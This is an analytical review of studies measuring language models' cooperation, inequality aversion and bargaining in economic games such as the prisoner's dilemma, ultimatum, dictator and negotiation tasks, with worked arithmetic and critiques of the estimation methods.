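Knowing the developer helps a lot in predicting a frontier model's cooperation rate, but doesn't help for the sixteen smaller models. It helps for frontier models because Anthropic's four all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%, while no other frontier model exceeds 56.2%. The rates for OpenAI's eight models span 52 percentage points, and those for Google's six span 48. These results suggest that the Claude models of this period, apart from Haiku, consistently cooperated often against fixed strategies. They don't show how far training methods account for that.

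Affonso has stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning. Turning on extended thinking changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by half a percentage point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two.

Other studies rank the developers differently. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of twelve, in which successful types spread until only one was left. When the strategies came from a plain prompt and all three types started out equal, the aggressive type took over in 14% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in only 2% with each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The only clear differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models, including Google's other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the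 most cooperative model and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most aggressive.

Zúñiga Bolívar still finds that the results correlate most strongly with the developer, but cautions against treating the developer as the cause. Each developer's model also coded its own strategies, so weak coding could look like a difference in character. Because the prompt assigned the attitude, the experiment measures how well a model writes aggressive and cooperative strategies more than which kind it would choose.

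The order of Llama and Qwen also reverses between studies. In Affonso's data, Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated more than twice as often as Llama 3.3 70B. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that a Llama model closely reproduced human patterns of cooperation, while a Qwen model stayed close to the selfish prediction of game theory. The studies tested different versions, and a model's family doesn't determine how it behaves.

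Estimating the effects of family and size together is a better way to judge families. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) did this for 41 open-weight models from twelve families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models played six group games, and the researchers scored each on a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (purely selfish play).

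The paper describes model size as the dominant predictor of cooperation. A model ten times larger scored 0.058 closer to the group's optimum. But the standard deviation between model families was 0.084, so coming from an unusually cooperative family can matter as much as a large difference in size. The estimate of that standard deviation is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.030 to 0.163. Gemma 4 and OLMo were the most cooperative families, and Granite 4 and Nemotron were the least.

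The choice of game mattered far more than either. In the weakest-link game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, play came close to the optimum 64% of the time, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in a game about sharing a common resource. Human groups do badly in the weakest-link game, usually sinking to an effort of 3 or 4 out of 10, whereas in public goods games they start by contributing 40% to 60% of their money and give less over time. A model's rank in one game therefore does little to predict its rank in another, although the six scores together helped predict how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports.

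### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the game strategically the same. Han and colleagues used this to test whether a cooperation rate is a stable property of a model. They had each of five models play 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, with the payoffs multiplied by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a police interrogation, and the prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

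| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The cooperation rates of all five models changed by more than chance would explain. Grok 4.20 was either the least or the most cooperative of the five, depending on the scale. Because the rates changed in different directions, their average varied by only 15 points, which hid most of the effect.

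The largest shifts came with payoffs below 1. Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas use whole numbers from 0 to 7, so his rankings probably avoid the largest reversals, but they still cover only one scale. GPT-5.4 Nano's rates suggest that the decline among OpenAI's small models didn't last. Even its lowest rate is far above GPT-5 Nano's 1.5%, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

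The effect of scale depended on the language of the prompt. For each of the five models, the swing was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. English was the most sensitive language for four of them. The differences may come from the prompts' wording rather than the language itself, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

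The prompt also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when called selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, GPT-5.4 Nano showed no clear effect, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Han and colleagues can't explain why. The interrogation story may contribute, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who talks to the police, which in this game means defecting, but that wouldn't explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties.

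## Estimating what a model values from the choices it makes

A cooperation rate depends on the game, the size of the payoffs and the opponent. Some researchers therefore estimate what values would explain a model's choices. If those values are stable, an estimate from one setting should help predict what the model does in another.

### Two kinds of aversion to inequality

The usual starting point is a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's utility is

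x − α(y − x) when the other player gets more, and

x − β(x − y) otherwise.

The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much it dislikes being ahead. Both are zero for a purely selfish player.

The formula predicts which offers a responder will refuse in the ultimatum game. Suppose the pie is 1 and the responder is offered a share s, less than half. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), because the proposer ends up ahead by 1 − 2s. Refusing is worth zero, so the responder refuses whenever s is below α/(1 + 2α). That cutoff is 27% of the pie at α = 0.6 and 33% at α = 1, and it stays below half however large α is.

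When the proposer alone decides the split, as in the dictator game, only β matters. Giving away one unit lowers the proposer's payoff by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β. The proposer therefore benefits from giving only if β exceeds 0.5, and in that case it gives until the split is even. It stops there because giving more would leave it with less than the other player. Under the formula, a dictator gives either half or nothing, so an offer of 30% must come from random variation or from a motive that the formula leaves out.

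Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, give typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. They had Gemma-7B, a small and now old Google model, play both roles in ultimatum games over pots of 2 to 10 units. They estimated the model's α at 0.454 and its β at 0.542, so β was larger than α, the reverse of the human order.

These estimates don't fit the model's behavior. An α of 0.454 implies refusing any offer below 24% of the total, yet the model accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 requires an α of at most 0.125. The β estimate comes from average offers in a game where the responder can refuse, so some of the apparent guilt could be caution about being refused.

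### Open models with a free hand

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by using a dictator game. The receiver could refuse an offer, but the proposer then kept the whole pot, so a refusal did the proposer no harm. They tested open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters. To check the models' understanding, they also ran a version in which the other player picks which share to take. Even a selfish player should then divide the pot evenly, and all eight models in that test came close to doing so.

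In the dictator game, most models still offered close to half. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing. The table gives the estimated parameters, converted from logarithms. Cook and colleagues use α and β the other way round, so the table swaps them to match the formula above. Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied.

| Model | Aversion to being ahead (β) | Aversion to being behind (α) |
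|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |

For comparison, Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human experiments whose two values convert to 0.42 and 0.49. They conclude that every model except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are.

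The sizes of these estimates are not very reliable. Eight of the nine models have a β above 1, which means that they would throw away a dollar of their own to be a dollar less far ahead. The likely cause is that a dictator game doesn't provide enough information to determine the parameters. Cook and colleagues estimate α, β and the noise parameter λ of a logit choice model, but the predicted offers depend on only two quantities. (2β − 1)/λ sets how fast an offer's probability falls off below half, and (1 + 2α)/λ sets how fast it falls off above half. For OLMo 2, halving λ and changing β to 2.09 and α to 0.30 gives exactly the same predictions, and that α is lower than either human figure.

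Part of the conclusion still holds. If α can't be negative, the same arithmetic gives a β of about 0.7 or more for all eight models that favored even splits, so those models do seem to dislike being ahead more than the average person does. The data don't show how much they dislike being behind, because a dictator never has to take the smaller share.

### The same game in disguise

Some models' explanations suggest that they were playing the better-known ultimatum game instead of the one they had been given. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 justified offering almost nothing by saying "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both treated a refusal as a loss, although under these rules it would leave them with everything. If so, an estimate of β reflects both the model's values and its misreading of the rules.

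Small changes in wording also had large effects. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% of the pot when asked to advise "Player A", but gave about 44% when asked to be Player A. Mistral Small 3.1 changed by a similar amount, but gave only about 16% when addressed directly as a participant.

Cook and colleagues then hid the social context. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a position at a discount, and keeps the position's full value if the buyer declines. The payoffs have the same structure as before, with the discount replacing the gift. Offers moved towards zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and technical, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the two currency versions.

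They suggest that the disguise works partly by steering models away from what they have read about dictator games. Another explanation is that a different norm applies. People expect someone who divides a windfall to share it, but not a trader to give a stranger a discount for no reason. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, an agent that buys or sells for a company will see prompts much closer to the currency version, so its generosity in a dictator game is a poor guide to how it will bargain.

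Giving the models fictional identities had less effect. Sixty detailed personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the six other models in that comparison. A more direct method was to compute the difference between a model's internal states when it was prompted to be "rational" and when it was prompted to be "fair", then add a multiple of that difference to its internal states while it answered. This moved offers in both directions, and at extreme strength it made even Gemma 3 share.

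### Larger stakes and different opponents

If a player cares about shares in the way Fehr and Schmidt assume, multiplying the pot by a thousand should not change the shares it offers or accepts. In the University of Chicago working paper *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested this in the ultimatum game with hypothetical pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or an AI. They ran each combination 50 times.

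The table gives average offers and each model's stated minimum acceptable share, as percentages of the pot. The middle columns show changes in offers, in percentage points.

| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold increase in the pot | Change when the responder is human | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.3 | +6.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | −23.6 | 11.8 |
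| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | 33.1 | −5.1 | +27.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | −1.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | +6.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | +12.9 | 36.3 |

Four of the six models gave away a smaller share as the pot grew. GPT-5 mini's share didn't depend on the size of the pot, and Gemma 3's rose. Cook and colleagues saw no meaningful effect of pot size, but they looked for a change per dollar, which could miss an effect that appears only when the pot grows tenfold.

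The effect of the stake also depends on the opponent, which the averages don't show. According to the most detailed regression, the DeepSeek model playing for itself offered a person half of the pot at every stake, but it offered another AI 54% of $10 and only 6% of $10,000. The rise in Gemma 3's offers comes mostly from cases where it advised a person dealing with an AI. Its recommended offer in those cases rose from nothing at $10 to about 86% of the pot at $10,000, which would be very bad advice.

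Three models often offered more than half, which Araujo and Uhlig call an "altruistic mode". The most extreme was Llama 3.3 70B, which gave away about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself but recommended offering only about 20% when advising a person. These choices may be more consistent than they look, since giving away a client's money is different from giving away one's own. The 20% figure is the relevant one for an agent that negotiates on somebody's behalf.

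No one with the Fehr-Schmidt utility would offer more than half, because they would end up with less than the responder. They wouldn't need to do so to avoid refusal either, since no responder with that utility refuses an even split. Many of the models' explanations nevertheless gave the risk of refusal as the reason. Mistral 7B, for instance, suggested keeping $1 and giving $9 to an AI, and called this fair. Araujo and Uhlig think that training on human feedback made these models overly accommodating. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

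Offering the least isn't the most profitable strategy either. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that people refuse anything below 25%, close to the cutoff for α = 0.6. When Gemma 3 and GPT-5 mini advised a person facing another person, they recommended offers so low that a typical person would have refused them. Under the 25% assumption, Gemma 3's offers lost the whole achievable payoff, and GPT-5 mini's lost 92% of it.

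The formula α = s/(1 − 2s) converts a responder's cutoff, s, into a value of α. It gives roughly zero for GPT-5 mini, 0.15 for Gemma 3, 0.25 for the DeepSeek model and 1.3 for Llama 3.2 3B. Mistral 7B's cutoff of 46.7% gives 7.1, but small changes in the cutoff have a large effect near 50%, and a cutoff of 45% would give 4.5.

### Estimating values and mistakes together

In all of these studies, an odd choice could reflect an unusual value or a mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents a Preference-Behavior Model that estimates both at once, with one set of parameters for what a player values and another for how the player turns those values into actions.

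The first set describes the utility of an outcome:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the player's own total payoff, Y is the partner's and E is an environmental outcome, such as the state of a shared resource. The weights m, q and e measure how much the player cares about money, the gap between the two payoffs and the environment. A negative q means the player prefers unequal payoffs. The altruism parameter a divides the weight on money between the two payoffs, from 0, where only the player's own counts, to 1, where only the partner's does.

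The sizes of m, q and e must add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling all three weights would look the same as choosing more consistently, which is similar to the problem with the dictator game.

With no environmental outcome, this is the Fehr-Schmidt utility with β = q/m + a and α = q/m − a. It also allows for the altruistic mode, since a player dividing a fixed sum does best by giving all of it away when a exceeds 0.5 + q/m.

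A public goods game shows how the second set of parameters works. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.7 to the partner, and that the partner copies the player's previous contribution. A selfish player loses 0.4 now by contributing a token but gains 0.7 in the next round, when the partner copies it. If it plans ahead, it contributes until the last round and then stops. The model allows five departures from this plan:

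1. **Discounting.** The player may count future gains for less. In this example, contributing pays only if a token in the next round is worth at least 0.57 of a token now.
2. **One-step planning.** On some share of its decisions, the player may ignore the future altogether. A selfish player then contributes nothing.
3. **Imprecision.** The player follows a logit choice model, and a precision parameter sets how reliably it picks the better action.
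4. **Repetition.** The player may tend to repeat its last action, or to avoid it.
5. **Lapses.** Now and then, the player may choose at random.

If w is the share of one-step decisions and l is the lapse rate, the probability of an action is

P = (1 − l)[(1 − w)P_far + wP_near] + l/11

P_far is the probability under far-sighted planning and P_near the probability under one-step planning. Discounting affects only P_far, while precision and repetition affect both. The last term spreads lapses evenly over the eleven possible actions, from 0 to 10 tokens.

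As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the last round helps to distinguish a far-sighted selfish player from an altruist. Here, a player that puts more than 36% of its money weight on its partner (0.4 divided by 1.1) still gains by contributing in that round. A player could also contribute late out of a habit of repeating its earlier choices, but habit can't explain a contribution in a single-round game. Abels and colleagues therefore vary the length of the game and the partner's rule.

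To fit the model, Abels and colleagues take a candidate set of values and error rates and compute the probability it assigns to each choice the language model made. The product of these probabilities measures how well the candidate explains the whole record. Bayesian estimation combines this with a starting assumption, which here favours far-sighted and consistent play, and weights every plausible candidate by its support. If selfishness and short-sightedness explain the record equally well, the estimate of altruism is a wide range. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

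### Three games and fifteen other tests

The experiments used three open models released in 2026: Gemma 4 31B from Google, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. None was among the most capable systems of its time. Each model played against a scripted partner, and its prompt included the partner's rule. Wrong guesses about the partner are a large part of the identification problem, and they should matter much less in this setup.

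The first game was a public goods game like the one above. The second was a collective-risk dilemma, in which players risked losing part of what they had kept if their combined contributions were too small. In the third, both players drew on a shared stock that regrew over time but collapsed if they took too much. For each game, the researchers sampled 500 scenarios of one to five rounds with different starting gaps, returns and environmental stakes. They ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each and the other 400 once.

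They repeated all of this with 24 persona profiles, short descriptions of what the model should care about. One describes someone who wants only to be as well off as possible, and another describes someone who wants the largest possible gap between people. In a control condition, the models got no profile.

Separately, the models took fifteen preference-elicitation tests, the kind economists and psychologists use to measure people's values. Ten were established and five were new. In some, the model chose how to split tokens with a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and either giving them to an environmental organization or using them to take European emission permits off the market.

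### Elicited values did not predict play

Without a persona, all three models weighted the other person's payoff about as heavily as their own in the elicitation tests, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Their environmental weights were also high in the tests and much lower in the games.

To test whether this affected behavior, Abels and colleagues used the values from the tests to predict play in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 differed most from the prediction in the public goods game, where they kept far more and left their partners far less than predicted.

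Aversion to the gap itself was close to zero in both settings, which seems to contradict the Federal Reserve results, but the models and the questions were different. When a player divides a fixed sum, every dollar it gives away both helps the other side and narrows the gap. Tests in which the total can change separate these two motives, and in those tests the models' choices suggested a concern for the total.

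At least one explanation for the gap between the tests and the games is unrelated to strategy. In the tests, the recipient was a person and the environmental options named real causes. In the games, the partner was a disclosed rule and the environmental outcome was a number in experimental units. A model could reasonably give both less weight. Abels and colleagues call for experiments that vary the number of competing goals separately from how the outcomes are presented, which would help settle whether this explains the gap.

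Personas narrowed the difference. The table gives the correlation between the values that the instructions described and the values that the researchers estimated.

| Model | In the games | In the elicitation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.85 | 0.84 |

These figures are high partly because many of the profiles are extreme. The models readily followed an instruction to care only about equality, but their choices differed less between profiles that were closer together. Profiles with a third of their weight on money and profiles with half produced almost the same average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. For the profile with all its weight on the environment, the estimated environmental weight should have been 1. It was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the shared-stock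 game.

### Predicting one game from another

These estimates are useful only if they predict choices that the researchers didn't use to make them. Within each game, Abels and colleagues fitted the model on three-quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. It predicted choices better than the persona's instructions did, even when the researchers refitted the error parameters around those instructions. It also did better on most measures than a version that estimated values but assumed nearly perfect play. Estimating values and estimating errors therefore both helped the model predict choices.

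They then used the parameters from one game, unchanged, to predict play in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player that follows its persona's instructions and almost never errs. The transferred model usually predicted the right action at least as often as the ideal player. It did worse when predicting Qwen 3.8's play in the shared-stock game, and when using parameters from the shared-stock game to predict Muse Glimmer's play in the public goods game. Predictions were generally best for Gemma 4 and worst for Muse Glimmer. Parameters from the collective-risk game were the most informative for all three models, possibly because that game shares features with both of the others.

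An ideal player is an easy baseline to beat on some of these measures. It assigns almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks highest, so a single unexpected choice gives it a very poor score. A harder test would give the ideal player the same error parameters as the transferred model.

The personas also limit what the transfer results show. A model told to care only about equality will show similar estimated values in every game because it is following the same instruction. The results, which average over 23 such profiles, show that the method can recover an instruction from one game and use it in another. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model without instructions has stable values of its own, and in the control condition the environmental weight did differ between games.

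### What this means for tests that ask models about their values

In the elicitation tests, models made choices with tokens at stake. Questionnaires that ask a model to describe its values are further removed from conduct, so they need at least as much checking. The elicitation tests overstated these three models' concern for others, which is more dangerous than understating it when someone is deciding whether to let a model negotiate unsupervised.

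Such tests picked up most of the broad differences between personas, so they can still serve as a quick check that an instruction has affected a model. To predict how a model will treat its counterparts, a developer would do better to estimate its values from one set of interactions and test the predictions on another, which should resemble the intended use. None of the three games involves offers, arguments or promises, so even predictions that transfer between them may not hold for the same models in a negotiation.

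### Measuring influence on a group decision

A different latent parameter describes how much a negotiator influences the result. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage model for tasks in which a team must agree on one option and each member gets a different reward from it. The paper applies the model to data from computer-based negotiation tasks of a kind used in educational assessment. It defines participants to include AI agents, so the method could in principle be used for language models.

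One of their tasks has four members and five options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Member 2 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Member 3 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| Member 4 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 |

In the first stage, the model scores each option by summing the members' rewards, weighted by their negotiation traits. A logit choice model then turns the scores into probabilities that the team will choose each option. In the worked example, the four members have traits of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Option 3, the favorite of the strongest member, gets a probability of 44%, and Option 1, the favorite of the weakest, gets 6%.

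The second stage allows for members who don't follow the team's decision. Member 2 earns only 25 from Option 3 and prefers Option 4. If members ignore the team's decision a quarter of the time and choose based on their own rewards instead, Member 2 submits Option 3 with a probability of 77%. This is slightly above 75% because Member 2 sometimes picks Option 3 even when choosing for itself.

To use this with language models, researchers would have to mix different models in each team and rotate them through the positions. Self-play would be useless here because the four members' rewards add up to 200 for every option, so if all four have the same trait, each option gets a probability of exactly 20%, whatever that trait is. Researchers would also need many tasks with known rewards, and a separate measure of honesty, because a model can gain influence by arguing well or by lying.

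The method would also need a term for fairness. Option 5 gives everybody 50, and its score is always the average of the other four, so it can never be the team's most likely choice under the method. A team that always chose Option 5 out of a commitment to equal shares would look like a team of equally influential members choosing at random. This mistake could be common with language models, many of which favor even splits.

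## Dividing items when the opponent matters: an empirical game between models

A firm can choose its own negotiating model but not its opponent's, and a model that does well against one opponent may do badly against another. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat the choice of negotiator as itself a game. In their bargaining task, two parties divide a set of items that they value differently. A deal loses value with each round of delay, and each party has an outside option.

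### Welfare and envy

Smithline and colleagues measure a division's welfare, the total value the parties place on the items they each get, and whether it is envy-free, meaning neither party would prefer the other's items. Suppose Ana values a camera at 6 and a bicycle at 4, while Ben values the camera at 3 and the bicycle at 7. If Ana takes the camera and Ben the bicycle, welfare is 13 and neither envies the other. If Ben takes both, welfare is 10 and Ana envies him.

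Unlike the sum, envy-freeness doesn't require comparing one party's points with the other's. But failed talks count as envy-free, because nobody gets any items. An envy-free deal can also leave a party worse off than no deal. If Ana could get 8 elsewhere, she should turn down the camera. A high rate of envy-free outcomes is therefore a good sign only if welfare is high too.

### From transcripts to a game between principals

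A principal is the person or firm that a model negotiates for. In an empirical meta-game, each principal's only move is to choose a negotiator, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt. Researchers have the negotiators bargain with one another many times and enter the average payoffs in a matrix. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no principal could gain by switching.

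The following payoffs are invented. Fair proposes even divisions and accepts most offers, while Tough demands a lot and rarely gives way.

| Negotiator | Payoff against Fair | Payoff against Tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7 | 4 |
| Tough | 9 | 2 |

If every principal used Fair, one that switched to Tough would raise its payoff from 7 to 9. If every principal used Tough, one that switched to Fair would raise its payoff from 2 to 4, because two tough negotiators often fail to agree. When many principals meet at random, the equilibrium is for half to use Fair and half to use Tough. Principals using either strategy then earn 5.5 on average, which is 1.5 less than if all of them used Fair.

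Fair remains in use only because two tough negotiators earn just 2 each when they meet. If they earned 3 each, the share of principals using Fair would fall from a half to a third. At 4 or more, no principal would use Fair.

Fair could also drive out Tough by refusing more of Tough's lopsided offers. If these refusals lower Fair's payoff against Tough from 4 to 3, and Tough's payoff against Fair from 9 to 6, Fair becomes the better choice against either opponent, and only Fair survives. Whether principals keep choosing a fair negotiator can therefore depend more on whether it rejects bad deals than on how it treats other fair negotiators.

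The equilibrium also determines which opponents count. Suppose there is a third negotiator, Muddled, which earns 5 against Fair, 1 against Tough and 4 against itself. Against Muddled, Tough earns 9 and Fair earns 6. In a tournament where each negotiator plays all three, Tough averages 6.7 and Fair 5.7. But Tough leads only because of its result against Muddled, which no sensible principal would choose, since Fair does better than Muddled against everyone. The equilibrium excludes Muddled, so Fair and Tough still earn the same. A single rating fitted to all the payoffs can adjust for weak opponents but can't show that a negotiator beats one kind of opponent and loses to another.

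In this kind of analysis, a negotiator's regret is how much a principal would lose by choosing it when everyone else plays the equilibrium. Muddled would earn 3 against the equilibrium, an even mix of Fair and Tough, compared with the equilibrium payoff of 5.5, so its regret is 2.5.

Each average comes from a limited number of games, so an error in one cell can change which negotiators survive. Smithline and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the recorded games, with repeats allowed, and redoing the analysis each time.

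### Whether fair conduct pays

Smithline and colleagues tested nine language-model variants alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple programmed strategies. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit. Among these negotiators, someone choosing a model to protect their own interests could have picked the same one as someone concerned with both parties.

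That result depends on which opponents were in the pool. A rigid programmed strategy, also called Tough, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. A tournament with only language models might not reveal these weaknesses if none of them bargains that stubbornly. Prompts with more strategic guidance also reduced blatant mistakes, so some of the differences between models may reflect how much help they need rather than how they are inclined to treat others. The two OpenAI models are now old, so their lead is weak evidence about current models.

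Newer evidence suggests that private and shared interests diverge as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games of three types, one of which involves allocating items. It measures capability partly by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. More capable models increased the joint surplus but also extracted more from weaker opponents, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurs among current frontier models. A weaker party may therefore gain nothing from a more capable counterpart, even though the joint surplus is larger. Differences in capability destabilised treaty negotiations less than they did the other two types of game.

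### What self-play misses

*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky et al., 2024) was an early test of language models in both self-play and cross-play. Pairs of models negotiated one or two issues, such as the rent for an apartment, and got nothing unless they agreed on every issue. Claude 2 reached agreement in 61% of its games against itself and 50% of its games against other models. GPT-4 reached agreement more often against other models (42%) than against itself (28%). GPT-3.5 had the best overall results in cross-play, ahead of the more capable GPT-4.

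At the time, models had trouble reaching any agreement. Fewer than one in ten games played by Meta's Llama 2 models qualified. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba agreed with copies of themselves 98.9% of the time in a supply-chain negotiation. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but in Liang and Xu's experiment the interesting differences are in the terms of the deals.

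In this experiment, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller doesn't. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. The prompts give the payoff formulas and tell the models to refuse any contract that would lose them money.

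Liang and Xu's results for the three flagship models are enough to fill in a meta-game matrix, although they don't analyse the meta-game themselves. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus, in percent. The 59.1 entry can be calculated from the averages they report.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
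| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

A buyer gets the largest share by using Qwen3-Max, whichever model is selling. Against Qwen3-Max, a seller keeps 40.9% with GPT-5.2, 38.8% with Gemini 3 Pro and only 8.6% with Qwen3-Max. In equilibrium, the buyer therefore uses Qwen3-Max and the seller uses GPT-5.2. The seller's best choice is uncertain, because the two-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could easily be chance with 240 negotiations per pairing. The matrix also doesn't account for delay. Qwen3-Max took the most rounds of all nine models in self-play, so a principal in a hurry might prefer a different buyer.

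Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest of the three models in cross-play. It had the highest average share as a buyer, 66.7%, but that average includes games against Qwen3-Max, which conceded far more than the other sellers. Qwen3-Max did not play itself in cross-play, so its average excludes these easier games. Qwen3-Max got a larger share than Gemini 3 Pro when buying from GPT-5.2, a seller both models faced.

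Self-play alone couldn't show whether Qwen3-Max is a strong buyer or a weak seller. The full matrix suggests it is both, since it is the most demanding buyer and the most yielding seller of the three models. Generosity probably doesn't explain its concessions as a seller, because a generous model should also give away surplus as a buyer.

### When poor bargaining looks like a social motive

Liang and Xu divide their models into three tiers by capability. In self-play, at least one party accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations in the lowest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Almost all these cases came from two models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o mini (a rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%).

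A buyer can end up with such a contract by forgetting that some stock may go unsold. Suppose demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40. In some periods fewer than 40 customers come, and in the others the buyer has nothing left to sell after the fortieth. It will sell about 36 units on average, for revenue of about 2,161, but a buyer that forgets about unsold stock expects 2,400. If the seller asks for 2,250, this buyer expects to make 150 but will lose 89 on average. The seller gains 1,050, which is more than the 961 surplus the whole deal creates.

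This buyer may have made an arithmetic mistake, and the seller can't know that it is causing a loss, because it doesn't know what demand the buyer faces. An observer who saw only the payoffs might miss this and call the buyer extremely generous and the seller exploitative.

Liang and Xu attribute 79% of the loss-making deals to miscalculated revenue, but that category contains every deal in which a buyer paid more than its expected revenue, so it could include buyers that calculated correctly and ignored the instruction to refuse. Miscalculation is still the more likely explanation for most of these deals, because buyers accepted losses more often than sellers did (5.1% against 1.4%) and have a harder calculation to do. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

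Measuring cooperation by joint surplus can also make a lack of skill look like a lack of cooperation. Deals between models in the lowest tier produced 91.0% of the best possible joint surplus, compared with 98.9% in the top tier, so weaker models would appear less cooperative. But across all nine models, 63% of the missing surplus came from deals in which both parties profited but agreed on the wrong quantity. Failed talks accounted for 24%, and loss-making deals for the rest.

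On some issues in Davidson and colleagues' games, both parties wanted the same outcome, so even a purely selfish negotiator had every reason to choose it. When two copies of GPT-4 reached agreement on such an issue, they got 99% of the possible payoff, whereas two copies of Claude 2 got only 61%. Self-interest can't explain Claude 2's shortfall. The two copies probably failed to discover that they wanted the same outcome.

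The length of a negotiation is also a poor guide to cooperation. Top-tier models haggled longest and created the most value, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for lowest-tier models. But some of the haggling was plainly self-interested. When GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5 mini bargained with each other, GPT-5.2 held out longer as the seller and made an average profit of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5 mini in the same role.

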